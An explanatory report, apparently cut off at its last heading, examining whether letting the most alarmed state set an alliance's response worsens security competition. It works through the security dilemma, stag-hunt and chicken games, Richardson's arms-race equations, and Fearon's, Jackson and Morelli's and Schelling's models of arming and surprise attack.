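# Does rewarding the most alarmed actor worsen security competition over time?

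## The claim and the ideas behind it

Security competition is rivalry in arms, alliances and territory among states or armed groups that have no higher authority to protect them. Much of it depends on guesses about what others intend, and those guesses differ. Suppose three allied states learn that a neighbour has moved a missile brigade to within range of all of them. State A puts the chance that the neighbour means to use the missiles at one in twenty, and State B at one in five. State C, which lost a war to this neighbour a generation ago, puts it at three in five and doubts that it would survive an attack. The alliance doesn't want C to feel abandoned, so it gives the response C asks for and deploys missiles of its own. The neighbour now faces a greater threat from all three states, whatever it originally intended.

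Alarm here means an actor's estimate, stated or felt, of how likely an attack by others is and how bad it would be. C's alarm was the highest, and it set the response. This report uses "highest-alarm rule" for any policy or practice that works this way. The rule can also favour a frightened rival. If the allies cancelled a military exercise because the neighbour said it was terrified of one, the highest alarm would again have set the response, but the result would be restraint.

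One argument holds that the rule leaves everyone less safe in the end. It has four links:

1. The highest alarm decides the response.
2. Deciding gives the alarmed actor an advantage, such as protection, money or concessions that calmer actors don't get.
3. Others answer with more alarm of their own, or with more arms.
4. Outcomes get worse over time as the rounds repeat.

Any of these ideas could fail while the others hold. Allies may overrule their most nervous member, or make it pay for the extra missiles. A rival may back down instead of arming, and an arms race may settle at a stable level.

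### Where the claim comes from

The claim joins arguments that different people made for different purposes, and no author appears to have put all four links together. The nearest classic statement is in Henry Kissinger's *A World Restored*, a study of European diplomacy after Napoleon. Kissinger wrote that a revolutionary power may sincerely feel threatened, but what distinguishes it is that "nothing can reassure it". It wants absolute security, which means absolute insecurity for all other states. That is a good reason to think nobody can safely satisfy an unlimited fear, but it leaves open whether others learn to be afraid in turn. However, Kissinger also warned that powers used to a long peace tend to dismiss as alarmists the people who see a real danger in time.

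Chatham House, a London policy institute, makes a similar argument about Russia. It says the Kremlin believes its own security needs take priority over those of its neighbours, and that nobody can meet Russia's stated concerns without making Ukraine and other countries less safe. Others have looked for the loop inside governments. *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington* (2023), an essay on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, describes hawks in both capitals trying to outdo one another while nobody wants to look weak. A Cato Institute chapter on threat inflation argues that US leaders and security organisations exaggerate dangers to keep support and protect their prerogatives.

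The closest formal result is in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), by the economists Baliga and Sjöström. It models two leaders, each unsure how hostile the other is, and an extremist who can only send a public message. When one leader's aggression makes the other more inclined to aggression, a hawkish extremist can frighten both into acting aggressively. Every kind of leader, even the most hawkish, would be better off without the extremist. This comes close to the third link. But the extremist decides nothing and the leaders meet only once, so the model includes neither the highest-alarm rule nor the long run over which competition is supposed to worsen.

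In ordinary speech, people call a harmful loop "negative feedback", and that is what someone means by saying that rewarding alarm creates negative feedback. Engineers use the phrase for a loop that damps itself, as when a thermostat switches off the heating once a room warms up. They call a loop that amplifies itself "positive feedback", even when the result is harmful. For example, a microphone too close to its loudspeaker howls because each pass through the amplifier makes the sound louder. *War* (2014), a study of the international system, uses the engineering sense and classes arms races as "positive feedback loops". The term "self-reinforcing loop", meaning any process whose result strengthens its own cause, avoids the confusion.

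### The security dilemma

The idea that fear can cause wars is very old. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) begins its survey of the idea with Thucydides, the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta, who named fear, honour and interest as motives for war and put most weight on the alarm that Athenian power caused in Sparta. Thomas Hobbes gave nearly the same list in *Leviathan* (1651): competition, diffidence and glory. He used "diffidence" to mean distrust, which he thought led people to attack for safety.

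Thucydides also described something close to the highest-alarm rule. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) retells his account, in which smaller cities did much to frighten Athens and Sparta. Envoys from Corcyra, which had no allies and wanted Athenian help, told Athens that war with Sparta was coming anyway. Envoys from Corinth, Sparta's ally, chided the Spartans for waiting while Athens grew stronger. Corinth and Corcyra were already in conflict, so both had something to gain from the great powers' fear.

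In a security dilemma, steps one side takes to feel safer make the other side feel less safe. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in 1950. The historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same thing a year later, stressing that each side feels its own fear vividly but can't feel the other's. When each side's defensive moves keep raising the other's fear and prompting further moves, the result is a spiral.

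In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its standard form. He began with householders, who can make themselves safer by barring their windows or avoiding dark streets, and nobody except a criminal has reason to mind. States can seldom make themselves safer without threatening others. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy big enough for that could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. Between the world wars, the British prime minister Ramsay MacDonald assured the Japanese that "Nobody wanted Japan to be insecure". Jervis commented that the problem was Britain's ships rather than its wishes.

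Misreading makes this worse. A state that knows its own arms are defensive tends to assume everyone else knows it too, and so takes any objection as evidence of bad intentions. Jervis's example is a 1949 exchange in the US Senate over the treaty that founded NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that thought the treaty was aimed at it should remember the biblical line that the guilty flee when no one pursues. On that reasoning, a frightened Soviet Union and an aggressive one would look the same to Washington.

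Jervis also argued that allies disagree, as A, B and C did, because they differ in how much they will give up for more safety and how likely they think a threat is. Between the world wars, France was willing to give up more than Britain and thought a threat was more likely. It kept a larger army and moved faster against German assertiveness, which Jervis thought may have caused needless hostility in the 1920s. Britain thought conciliation could win Germany over and continued that policy into the 1930s, when Hitler was in power, so neither country's level of alarm was right for the whole period.

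### Three games

Game theory can show more exactly when fear leads to conflict. In *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, Baliga and Sjöström (2009) fit three well-known games into one set of payoffs. Two states each choose whether to arm or hold back, where "arm" can mean any hostile step, such as sending troops into disputed land. If both hold back, each gets 0. A state that arms gets *h*, its hostility, if the other holds back, and *h* − *c* if the other arms too. *h* is negative for a state that would rather not arm. A state that holds back while the other arms loses *d*. Each state knows its own *h* but can only guess at the other's. Game theorists call a private characteristic like this a player's type.

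Let *p* be the chance that the other side arms. Arming is then worth *h* − *cp* on average, and holding back is worth −*dp*. So a state arms when

*h* + (*d* − *c*)*p* > 0.

If facing an armed rival unarmed is worse than a clash between two armed sides (*d* > *c*), a higher *p* pushes a state towards arming. Economists call the two sides' actions in this case strategic complements, because one side's aggression makes the other more inclined to aggression. If the clash is worse (*c* > *d*), a higher *p* pushes a state towards holding back, and the actions are strategic substitutes. The illustrative numbers below meet Baliga and Sjöström's conditions for each game, and each cell lists the row state's payoff first.

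**Stag hunt** (*h* = −1, *c* = 2, *d* = 4)

| | Other arms | Other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Arms** | −3, −3 | −1, −4 |
| **Holds back** | −4, −1 | 0, 0 |

The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a rabbit. Both states like mutual restraint best, but each would rather arm if it expects the other to. With these payoffs, a state arms once *p* passes one half. If the allies' estimates of their neighbour are treated as values of *p*, only C would arm on its own judgement, but all three arm under the highest-alarm rule. If the neighbour has the same payoffs, it then has good reason to arm too, and every state gets −3 instead of the 0 it would have got from mutual restraint.

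How bad an attack would be matters as much as how likely it is. If *d* rises from 4 to 10, the threshold drops from one half to one in eight, so B arms too, even though its estimate of the neighbour hasn't changed. Voicing fear can also do damage. Jervis pointed out that a hunter who voices suspicion of the others makes them expect that hunter to defect, which makes them more likely to defect too. A small chance of meeting a state that would arm no matter what can set off the same process, and the fear can then spread to states that are much less hostile.

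Officials sometimes reason in tables like this one and leave out a cell. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, compared the cases in which only Britain built a line, only Russia did, and both did, and concluded that Britain should build without considering the case in which neither did.

**Chicken** (*h* = 1, *c* = 4, *d* = 2)

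| | Other arms | Other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Arms** | −3, −3 | 1, −2 |
| **Holds back** | −2, 1 | 0, 0 |

In a game of chicken, a clash is the worst outcome for both sides, and fear has the opposite effect. A state arms only while *p* is below one half, so A and B would press forward and C would give way. If C's judgement decided for the alliance, the alliance would back down and the neighbour would keep its advantage. Baliga and Sjöström choose between the two possible outcomes by the rule that the more hostile state presses and the other yields. Visible fear puts a state at a disadvantage in this game, unless others take it as a sign that the state will lash out. Jervis noted that players of chicken sometimes gain by seeming irrational or unable to retreat.

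**Prisoner's dilemma** (*h* = 1, *c* = 2, *d* = 4)

| | Other arms | Other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Arms** | −1, −1 | 1, −4 |
| **Holds back** | −4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In a single round of this game, each state does better by arming, whatever the other does. Both arm, and both are worse off than if neither had. Fear does not cause this result, because a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would arm anyway. The table differs from the stag hunt table only in the value of *h*.

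Writers on the security dilemma disagree about which game describes it. Slantchev (2005), in the university lecture *The Security Dilemma*, uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reserve the term for the stag hunt. The stag hunt suits the claim about alarm much better, because it is the only one of the three games in which fear leads two states to arm when both would prefer restraint.

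So the third link needs strategic complements. A later paper, *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjostrom, 2020), uses a bargaining model to show that actions are complements when conflict does fairly little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise they are substitutes. If that is right, the claim should hold best where a quick strike is advantageous, and much less well where any war would ruin both sides.

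### Security seekers and greedy states

C's neighbour could be a security seeker, which wants only to be safe, or a greedy state, which would want gains even if it were safe, though it can also be afraid. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, preferred "greedy" to the usual "aggressive" or "expansionist" because a state may also expand out of fear, and the usual words don't distinguish the two motives.

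A state may put a missile brigade near the border for safety or to prepare for aggression, and the right response depends on which. Jervis set out both cases in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the spiral model, both sides mainly want safety, but threats or new weapons confirm each side's worst suspicions, so the remedy is reassurance. In the deterrence model, one side wants more than it has and is watching for weakness. Concessions encourage it, so the remedy is strength and a clear willingness to use it. Joseph Nye, whom Baliga and Sjöström quote, describes the First World War as an unwanted spiral of hostility and the Second as a failure to deter Hitler.

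The policies suited to greedy and insecure states work against each other. According to *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024), the standard advice for dealing with a greedy rival is for the United States to build up its military advantages, communicate resolve and weaken the rival economically and politically. Doing this to an insecure state gives it more to fear, but a greedy state that is reassured may take what it can get. Jervis thought that people who understood the security dilemma too well were prone to the mistake of reassuring greedy states, and he counted British policy towards Hitler as an example.

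In a 1997 article, Charles Glaser argues that a state in doubt should not assume the worst, because doing so leads to policies that are too competitive and provocative. Assuming the worst would amount to adopting the highest-alarm rule in advance. Glaser also noted that a state that demands a great deal of security may become harder to deter, so its rivals can feel less safe when they learn how much security it wants. If so, a display of alarm can feed a spiral even before any state has bought weapons.

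A security seeker that believes its rival is greedy sees taking territory as useful protection. Glaser argued that its preferences then shift from those of the stag hunt to those of the prisoner's dilemma. Some of Glaser's game theorist colleagues objected that payoffs should stay fixed whoever the opponent is, and Glaser conceded that a proper treatment needs a game with several rounds. The political scientist Randall Schweller disagreed more deeply, arguing that there is no security dilemma at all where a greedy state exists. On that view, much of what looks like a spiral is ordinary resistance to an aggressor, and the most alarmed state may just have been the first to notice the threat.

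Many real rivals are probably both expansionist and afraid. Branislav Slantchev's lecture described the Soviet Union this way: the United States had to deter it from spreading communism by force and reassure it about its hold on Eastern Europe. Measures that serve one aim tend to undermine the other. Slantchev considers a "revisionist and scared" opponent the worst kind, because added threats may panic it into attacking and added reassurance may persuade it that an attack would succeed.

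## Arms races as action and reaction

The stag hunt and similar games give each state a single choice, but an arms race can run for years, with each side's new weapons prompting the other to build more. The standard equations for this process come from Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist who began trying to describe the causes of war mathematically during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares the equations' role in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand in economics.

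### Richardson's equations

Let *x* be the alliance's level of arms and *y* its neighbour's. Richardson assumed that they change over time like this:

*dx*/*dt* = *ry* − *mx* + *q*

*dy*/*dt* = *sx* − *ny* + *w*

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two arsenals grow. The reaction coefficients *r* and *s* measure how strongly each side responds to the other's arms. The restraint coefficients *m* and *n* measure how strongly the expense and fatigue of its own arms restrain each side. The terms *q* and *w* are standing grievances, which push a side to arm however little the other has. They are negative for a contented side.

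Alarm can enter these equations in two places. A fear that grows with the rival's arsenal raises *r* or *s*, while a fear left over from an old defeat stays the same whatever the rival builds, so it acts like a grievance. Richardson thought people often confuse the two. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, quotes his view that much of what people blame as aggressive intentions "is really only defensiveness".

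The two sides are in balance when neither arsenal is changing, so that *mx* = *ry* + *q* and *ny* = *sx* + *w*. Solving these together gives

*x* = (*nq* + *rw*) / (*mn* − *rs*)

*y* = (*mw* + *sq*) / (*mn* − *rs*)

To see whether the sides return to this point after a disturbance, let *X* be the distance of the alliance's arms from their balance level. Eliminating the neighbour's arms leaves one equation:

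*d*²*X*/*dt*² + (*m* + *n*) *dX*/*dt* + (*mn* − *rs*)*X* = 0

Its solutions grow or shrink at the rates ½[−(*m* + *n*) ± √((*m* − *n*)² + 4*rs*)]. Both rates are negative exactly when *mn* > *rs*, meaning the product of the two restraints exceeds the product of the two reactions. Any disturbance then dies away, so the balance is stable.

### One alarmed side

Suppose, for illustration, that both restraints and both grievances equal 1, and that the alliance's reaction depends on whose judgement it follows. If it follows B, the moderate member, *r* is 0.5. If it follows C, the most alarmed, *r* is 1.5.

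| Alliance's reaction (*r*) | Neighbour's reaction (*s*) | Product (*rs*) | Alliance's arms | Neighbour's arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | no balance | no balance |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 2.9 | 1.3 |

With B's judgement both sides settle at 2. The highest-alarm rule takes the alliance to 10 and the neighbour to 6, though nothing about the neighbour has changed. Suppose the two sides take turns. The newly alarmed alliance wants 4 units when the neighbour has 2. The neighbour responds by going to 3, so the alliance wants 5.5. Each of the alliance's increases is three-quarters of the one before, because the product of the two sides' reactions is 0.75, and the increases add up to 8. If *r* is 2, every increase is as large as the last and the race never ends, and if *r* is above 2, each increase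 is larger than the last.

If the neighbour is calm, with a reaction of only 0.1, C's judgement raises the alliance's arms from 1.6 to 2.9 and hardly affects the neighbour's. Even with *r* = 2, the alliance's arms would level off at about 3.8. So one side's alarm makes both sides spend more, but a calm rival can limit the increase.

This matters for the third link of the claim, in which others respond to alarm by becoming alarmed themselves. If the coefficients stay fixed, adopting C's judgement brings one costly adjustment and then a new balance. Security keeps deteriorating only if the neighbour also becomes more reactive, and a small increase can be enough. When *r* is 1.5, the balance disappears once the neighbour's reaction rises from 0.5 to two-thirds.

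A larger standing grievance does less damage. If the alliance keeps B's reaction but its grievance triples, the two sides settle at about 4.7 and 3.3. No grievance can remove the balance, because *q* and *w* don't appear in the stability condition. But two contented states can still race if their reactions are strong. If both reactions are 2, both restraints 1 and both grievances −1, the balance point is 1 unit each, but it is unstable. The two states disarm if both start slightly below it, and their arms grow without limit if both start slightly above it.

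It is less clear that the alliance is worse off in security. At 10 to 6 it outguns a neighbour it used to match, and some governments would pay for that. The equations track only arms and include no decision to go to war, so they can't show whether the alliance is safer. Richardson suggested that runaway growth in arms could end in war, but as Smith points out, it could also end in bankruptcy.

### Extra states, delays and rivalry

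Smith notes that an arms race among three countries can be unstable even if any two of them would be stable alone. For instance, if every reaction is 0.6 and every restraint is 1, any two countries would reach stable arms levels, because the product of their reactions, 0.36, is less than the product of their restraints, 1. With three countries, each reacts to two rivals, for a combined reaction of 1.2. That exceeds its restraint of 1, so the race escalates without limit.

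Slow reactions may also upset a balance. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, study a version in which both sides respond to arms levels as they were some time ago, because intelligence, parliamentary debate and factory construction all take time. They show that even when *mn* > *rs*, the balance is lost if the delay exceeds

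π[(*m* + *n*) − √((*m* + *n*)² − 4(*mn* − *rs*))] / 4(*mn* − *rs*)

This limit is a third of the one found by Hill, who first added a delay to the model. If the coefficients in the table are yearly rates, it is about 1.05 years when the alliance follows B and 0.84 years when it follows C, so alarm shortens the delay at which the model stays stable. Past the limit, arms levels swing up and down in widening cycles. Faria and Martynyuk conclude that beyond some reaction time peace is impossible "even if both sides desire it". The model doesn't support so strong a claim, because it delays each side's restraint as well as its reaction to the rival, and a government usually knows its own current military budget. If only the reaction to the rival came late, *mn* > *rs* would be enough for stability whatever the delay.

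Richardson also considered states that react to the gap between the two arsenals instead of the size of the rival's, a motive he called rivalry as opposed to fear. The alliance's reaction term becomes *r*(*y* − *x*), so its own arms reduce its urge to build, and the balance is always stable. An alliance that wants only to keep level with its neighbour therefore can't start a runaway race, however strongly it reacts to the gap. Richardson rejected this version because arms races do occur.

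Richardson had in mind the race before 1914. He took the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which together rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and assumed for simplicity that the two alliances had equal coefficients. His equations then imply that the gap between total spending and some starting level should grow at a constant percentage rate. The data fit a starting level of about £195 million. Spending above that level was about £4 million in 1909, then £10 million, £20 million, £44 million and £94 million, roughly doubling each year. He interpreted the £195 million as the amount of defence spending that goodwill between the alliances could just offset.

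The fit is striking, but it rests on four year-to-year changes, and growth like this can occur without two sides reacting to each other. Smith lists other possible causes, such as a military-industrial complex inside each country, or both countries responding to a third. The peace researcher Dieter Senghaas thought that studies of how particular weapons came about made the action-reaction account "at least highly dubious". According to Smith, later statistical work has found only limited evidence of stable equations like Richardson's.

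### States that choose

The main theoretical objection to Richardson's model is that nobody in it chooses anything. The alliance in the table keeps building to 10 without considering whether 10 is worth the money, what the neighbour will do next or whether to attack. Richardson acknowledged this, saying the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

The Stanford political scientist James Fearon has tried to model states that think before they arm. In his draft paper *Arming and Arms Races* (2011), two states decide in each period whether to build a unit of arms and then whether to attack. Arms accumulate, and in the simplest version an attacker wins if the ratio of its forces to the defender's reaches some minimum, such as 1.5 to 1. If conquest is worth more than the cost of building, both states build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the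 other added none. With a ratio of 1.5, they stop at three units each, because one more unit would give an advantage of only 4 to 3. At two each, it would give 3 to 2, which is enough to win. If attackers need a ratio of 3, the states stop at one unit each. If any advantage were enough, they would build forever.

This is a stable race in Richardson's terms, but unlike his states, these stop because further arms would gain them nothing. Restraint is also dangerous if it comes too early. In the 1.5 case, a state that fails to build in any of the first three periods is certain to be attacked or coerced. If C is the only ally that sees this, the alliance should follow C. However, the danger comes from both states wanting each other's territory. When conquest isn't worth the cost of the weapons, neither state builds anything.

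In this model, states may still go to war to avoid the expense of an arms race. In a version where more arms raise the chance of victory without guaranteeing it, states that expect a long buildup before arms reach a stable level may prefer to fight at once at even odds. This is more likely when military technology favours attack, because the stable level is then higher.

Fearon also models a greedy state facing a security seeker. If the security seeker were certain to arm, the greedy state would have no reason to, and if the greedy state were certain not to arm, the security seeker could save its money. Each therefore arms with some probability. In five sets of illustrative numbers, at least 97% of the time the security seeker armed and the greedy state did not, and the overall chance of war was between 0.2% and 1.5%. But if both armed in the first round, the chance of war from then on was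 between about 2% and 46%. Arms races in these examples were usually short, but they became more dangerous as they continued.

Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, comes closer to the idea of a self-reinforcing loop. Here arms also influence how states settle their disputes, and the loop arises because arming to deter makes living with the status quo less attractive. Suppose that two states each have an income of 100 a year. The winner of a war would have 150 a year and would never need to arm again, and the loser would have nothing. (These numbers are illustrative rather than Fearon's, and they leave out the damage done by fighting.)

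A state that spends 10 a year on arms has 90 left and prefers peace as long as its chance of winning a war is below 60%. If it spends 20, it has 80 left and prefers peace only while that chance is below about 53%. If each state's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' total arms, a rival must spend 6.7 to deter it in the first case and 17.5 in the second. Holding the state's chance of winning at 60% would have taken only 13.3. The rival must spend the other 4.2 because the state's own arming has made it less content with peace.

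Neither state in this example misreads the other. If a state did overestimate a threat and arm heavily against it, the expense would give that state a better reason to attack, and its rival would be right to worry more. Fearon contrasts this with the usual security dilemma, in which the problem is that peaceful states are unsure of each other's intentions. States can limit the loop by agreeing to hold down their arms, as long as neither comes to prefer war. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, extends the model to cases where war breaks out, and argues that states' welfare first falls and then rises as attack becomes easier.

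### Arming that prevents war

Jackson and Morelli's *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (2007) gives the best reason to doubt that more arms always make things worse. In its model, two countries choose their arms at the same time, see what the other has chosen and then decide whether to fight. When war is very costly, there is an equilibrium in which nobody arms or attacks. When the cost of war is low enough, there is an equilibrium in which war is certain, because fighting now saves the cost of arming later. At intermediate costs, war breaks out in each period with a probability strictly between zero and one.

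Lasting peace is impossible in that middle range. If two countries matched each other's arms and never fought, either could save money by trimming its forces a little, because war would be too expensive for the other to attack over a small gap. But if both kept cutting, one could gain by arming heavily and attacking. Countries therefore vary their arms, and Jackson and Morelli prove that three kinds of arms level must appear. Doves arm lightly and are sometimes attacked, while hawks arm heavily and sometimes attack doves. Deterrents arm enough to keep some would-be attackers away, but arming at that level to attack weaker countries isn't worthwhile.

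The mixture of heavily and lightly armed countries depends on the deterrents. If there were only hawks and doves, and heavy arms did at least as well as light arms against a dove, they would have a greater advantage against a hawk because they would also ward off an attack. Every country would then choose heavy arms. Deterrents reduce the advantage of heavy arms, so some countries are still willing to arm lightly.

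In this model, an alarmed state makes war less likely by raising its arms from the dove level to the deterrent level, but it may become the attacker if it goes on to the hawk level. Whether the highest-alarm rule helps therefore depends on how high the most fearful estimate is.

In Jackson and Morelli's model, when weapons become more decisive, so that a hawk is surer of beating a dove, more countries choose the deterrent level of arms and war becomes less common, although military spending may rise. In Fearon's draft, more decisive weapons make war more likely. The difference probably comes from how arms build up. Fearon's states must build up to a stable level one unit at a time, and decisive weapons lengthen that buildup. Countries in the other model start again from zero in each period, so there is no arms race in the ordinary sense. Jackson and Morelli acknowledged this limitation and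 thought that some risk of war would remain if arms could accumulate.

The outcome also depends on timing. In an earlier model by Robert Powell, countries take turns adjusting their arms, and the result is a permanent armed peace.

Jackson and Morelli also ask what happens when a dove can sometimes buy off a hawk with the smallest payment that will prevent an attack. As such deals become more likely, war becomes rarer overall, but more countries choose heavy arms, and war is more likely whenever no deal is available. Total welfare stays the same until deals become very likely. The payments make being a dove less risky, so the strategies balance again only when doves meet more hawks. This resembles the second link of the claim, but the payment goes to the more heavily armed country, regardless of how frightened it is. Both sides in the model know each other's arms and aims, so neither can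 be more afraid than the facts justify. Models with private types drop the assumption that each side has this knowledge.

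## Reciprocal fear in a single encounter

A state that can only guess at its rival's type has to decide how much weight to give a small chance of disaster. The best argument for acting on extreme fear is that a precaution is worth buying when it reduces the expected damage, meaning the probability of an attack times the damage it would do, by more than the precaution costs. Suppose an attack would do damage worth 100 and has a 3% chance of happening, so the expected damage is 3. A precaution that costs 1 and halves the damage lowers the total expected loss to 1 + 0.03 × 50 = 2.5. The state should therefore buy it, even though there is a 97% chance that no attack will come.

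The larger the possible loss, the smaller the chance of attack needed to justify a precaution. If an attack would cause a loss of 10,000, the same precaution would be justified at any chance above one in 5,000. State C, which doubts that it would survive an attack, is close to this position. C can therefore agree with an ally that an attack is unlikely and still want the missiles.

The American political scientist John Mearsheimer based his theory of great powers on similar assumptions. According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky, these include that states "can never be certain about other states' intentions" and that survival is their main goal. Mearsheimer concluded that great powers will fear one another, rely on themselves and gather as much power as they can.

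The argument's weak step is the move from uncertainty to worst-case behaviour. The arithmetic needs a probability, but a state that arms against every attack it can't rule out ignores how likely each attack is. *Dueling Realisms* (Brooks 1997) divides realists in international relations between those who expect states to respond to the mere possibility of conflict and those who expect them to respond to its probability. Charles Glaser's objection concerns what states can learn. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay 2013) summarises it as the claim that two security seekers who recognise each other as such should not find it hard to cooperate, and that uncertainty alone doesn't rule this out.

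The precaution may also frighten the rival and raise the chance of attack above 3%. If the chance rises to 8%, the total becomes 1 + 0.08 × 50 = 5, and the state is worse off than it would have been without the precaution. The precaution is worthwhile only if the chance of attack stays below 4%.

The allies still disagree, however, because they start from different estimates of the chance of an attack. Suppose all three agree that the missiles will add five percentage points to that chance. A, which starts at 5%, compares an expected cost of 5 without the missiles to 6 with them, and says no. C, which starts at 60%, compares 60 to 33.5 and says yes. Anyone who starts above 7% should say yes, which includes B. So C can accept everything A says about provocation and still be right to want the missiles, if C's starting estimate is right.

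The sum also leaves out everyone except the neighbour. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, studies the "Dark Forest" argument that a civilisation which detects another should strike at once. In one example, an agent knows an enemy is about to attack. Striking first gives it 2.63 expected steps of survival out of three, against 1.91 for doing nothing. Striking stays better whatever the agent believes about bystanders it hasn't noticed, as long as the chance that one of them acts is below about 45%. With two hundred later steps instead of two, the limit falls to about 4%. Above these limits, striking may still be best, but that depends on what one assumes about the bystanders.

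### The burglar downstairs

The five extra points were an assumption. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether fear alone could produce them between two sides that both reason correctly. In the version printed in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) begins with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or may think the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on. Either might then shoot in self-defence, even though the other would only have shot for the same reason.

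To test whether the chain of fears adds anything, Schelling gave each side a known probability of attacking when it shouldn't, whether from irrationality, by accident or because it secretly prefers war. In the main example, lasting peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5 and a simultaneous clash 0. If both probabilities are 0.2, both sides hold back and the risk does not change. If one is 0.8 and the other 0.2, both sides attack for certain. There is no intermediate outcome, and the fears about fears make no difference, because two calculating players either have enough reason to attack at the outset or don't.

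Schelling also noticed that the smaller of the two probabilities doesn't matter. If the larger one is over the limit, war follows even if the smaller is 0.

### The more suspicious side decides

Acemoglu and Wolitzky give the limit in a more general form. Each side is either normal or a bad type that always attacks. A normal side gets these payoffs:

| | Other holds back | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
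| **Holds back** | 1 | −*l* |
| **Attacks** | *g* | 0 |

Here *g* is the gain from striking first, which is less than 1, and *l* is the loss from being struck while holding back. Let *m* be a side's mistrust, the probability it gives to the other being a bad type. If normal types on the other side hold back, then holding back is worth (1 − *m*) − *ml*, and attacking is worth (1 − *m*)*g*. Holding back is at least as good when

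*m* ≤ (1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *l*).

With *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1, the cutoff is one third. If *g* and *l* both equal *h*, the cutoff is 1 − *h*, which is Schelling's limit.

Peace is possible only if both sides' mistrust is below the cutoff, so it depends on the more suspicious side. Suppose C, whose mistrust is 60%, faces a neighbour that has no doubts about C's motives. C attacks because it thinks the neighbour is probably bad. The neighbour knows how C thinks, so it expects the attack and attacks too. This happens even if everyone knows that C is a normal state that wants peace. If B, whose mistrust is 20%, faced the same neighbour, peace would be possible.

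This has the same effect as the highest-alarm rule, though nobody has adopted it. No ally has to give way to C, and the neighbour only has to predict what C will do next, not fear C's intentions in general. The fear needn't be reasonable either. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that *m* can be the true probability or one that a side believes "for whatever reason", as long as both sides know what it is.

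However, alarm matters here only when it crosses the limit. Raising C's mistrust from 60% to 90% changes nothing, nor does raising B's from 20% to 30%. Mistrust below the limit doesn't guarantee peace, because if each side expects the other to attack, both will. The limit can also move. Schelling showed that a suspicious side may be better off if it can't launch a surprise attack. With *g* and *l* both at 0.5, C's mistrust of 60% is over the limit of 50%. If C lost its ability to launch a surprise attack, its *g* would fall to 0 and its limit would rise to two thirds. C would then hold back, the neighbour would know it, and both would gain. On this reasoning, C should be willing to pay for improvements to its neighbour's alert system.

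The order of moves also matters. Suppose one side moves first and the other sees what it did. Attacking first is now worth 0, because the other side will fight back. A normal first mover therefore holds back if its mistrust is below 1/(1 + *l*), or one half in the example. The second mover's mistrust no longer matters, because a bad type never holds back, so a peaceful first move proves that the first mover is normal. If the calmer side moves first and its rival can see the move, the rival's alarm need not affect the outcome.

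That depends on the second mover reading the first move correctly. If it mistakes a peaceful move for a hostile one a quarter of the time, the first mover's cutoff returns to one third, and the cutoff falls further as mistakes become more common.

### Nerves, votes and false alarms

Schelling did find ways for fear to reinforce itself gradually. In the simplest, the householder and burglar act on fright instead of calculating. Each is more likely to fire the more frightened they are, and becomes more frightened as the other becomes more likely to fire, so the two probabilities raise each other, much like the arsenals in Richardson's equations.

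A committee can also become more likely to attack as the danger grows, even if no member panics. Its members have different thresholds for war, so more of them vote to attack as the danger seems to grow. If the result also depends on chance, such as who is absent that day, the probability of attack rises smoothly with the danger, and the enemy can respond to that probability.

The rule for counting votes then matters a great deal. Suppose each of the three allies has a 10% chance, independently of the others, of mistaking an exercise for an invasion. If one mistaken member is enough to trigger a response, the alliance responds wrongly to 27% of exercises. If it takes two, the figure is under 3%. But if each member also has an independent 10% chance of missing a real invasion, an alliance that acts on the highest alarm misses 0.1% of invasions, while one that waits for a majority misses nearly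 3%. Whether the highest-alarm rule is a good one depends on which mistake does more harm, which in turn depends on how the other side responds to false alarms. In practice, the allies' errors are unlikely to be independent because they often share intelligence, which would narrow the gap between the two rules.

Schelling's main example was a military warning system, which involves the same tradeoff. A radar crew can demand strong evidence before it reports an attack and risk mistaking a bomber for a seagull, or accept weak evidence and risk starting a war over a false alarm. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will rationally accept weaker evidence. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, so its rival has reason to lower its own standard of evidence.

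As in Richardson's equations, the process stabilizes if the two sides' responses are weak enough and otherwise escalates without limit. Even when it stabilizes, both sides end up with a greater risk of accidental war than they would have agreed to. Schelling calculated that if each is equally likely to attack on purpose, both would do better with no warning systems than with the ones they would choose separately. However, if a rival's greater alertness makes a surprise attack less likely to succeed, a state has more to lose from attacking by mistake and may respond by becoming more careful.

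### Contagion from a few greedy types

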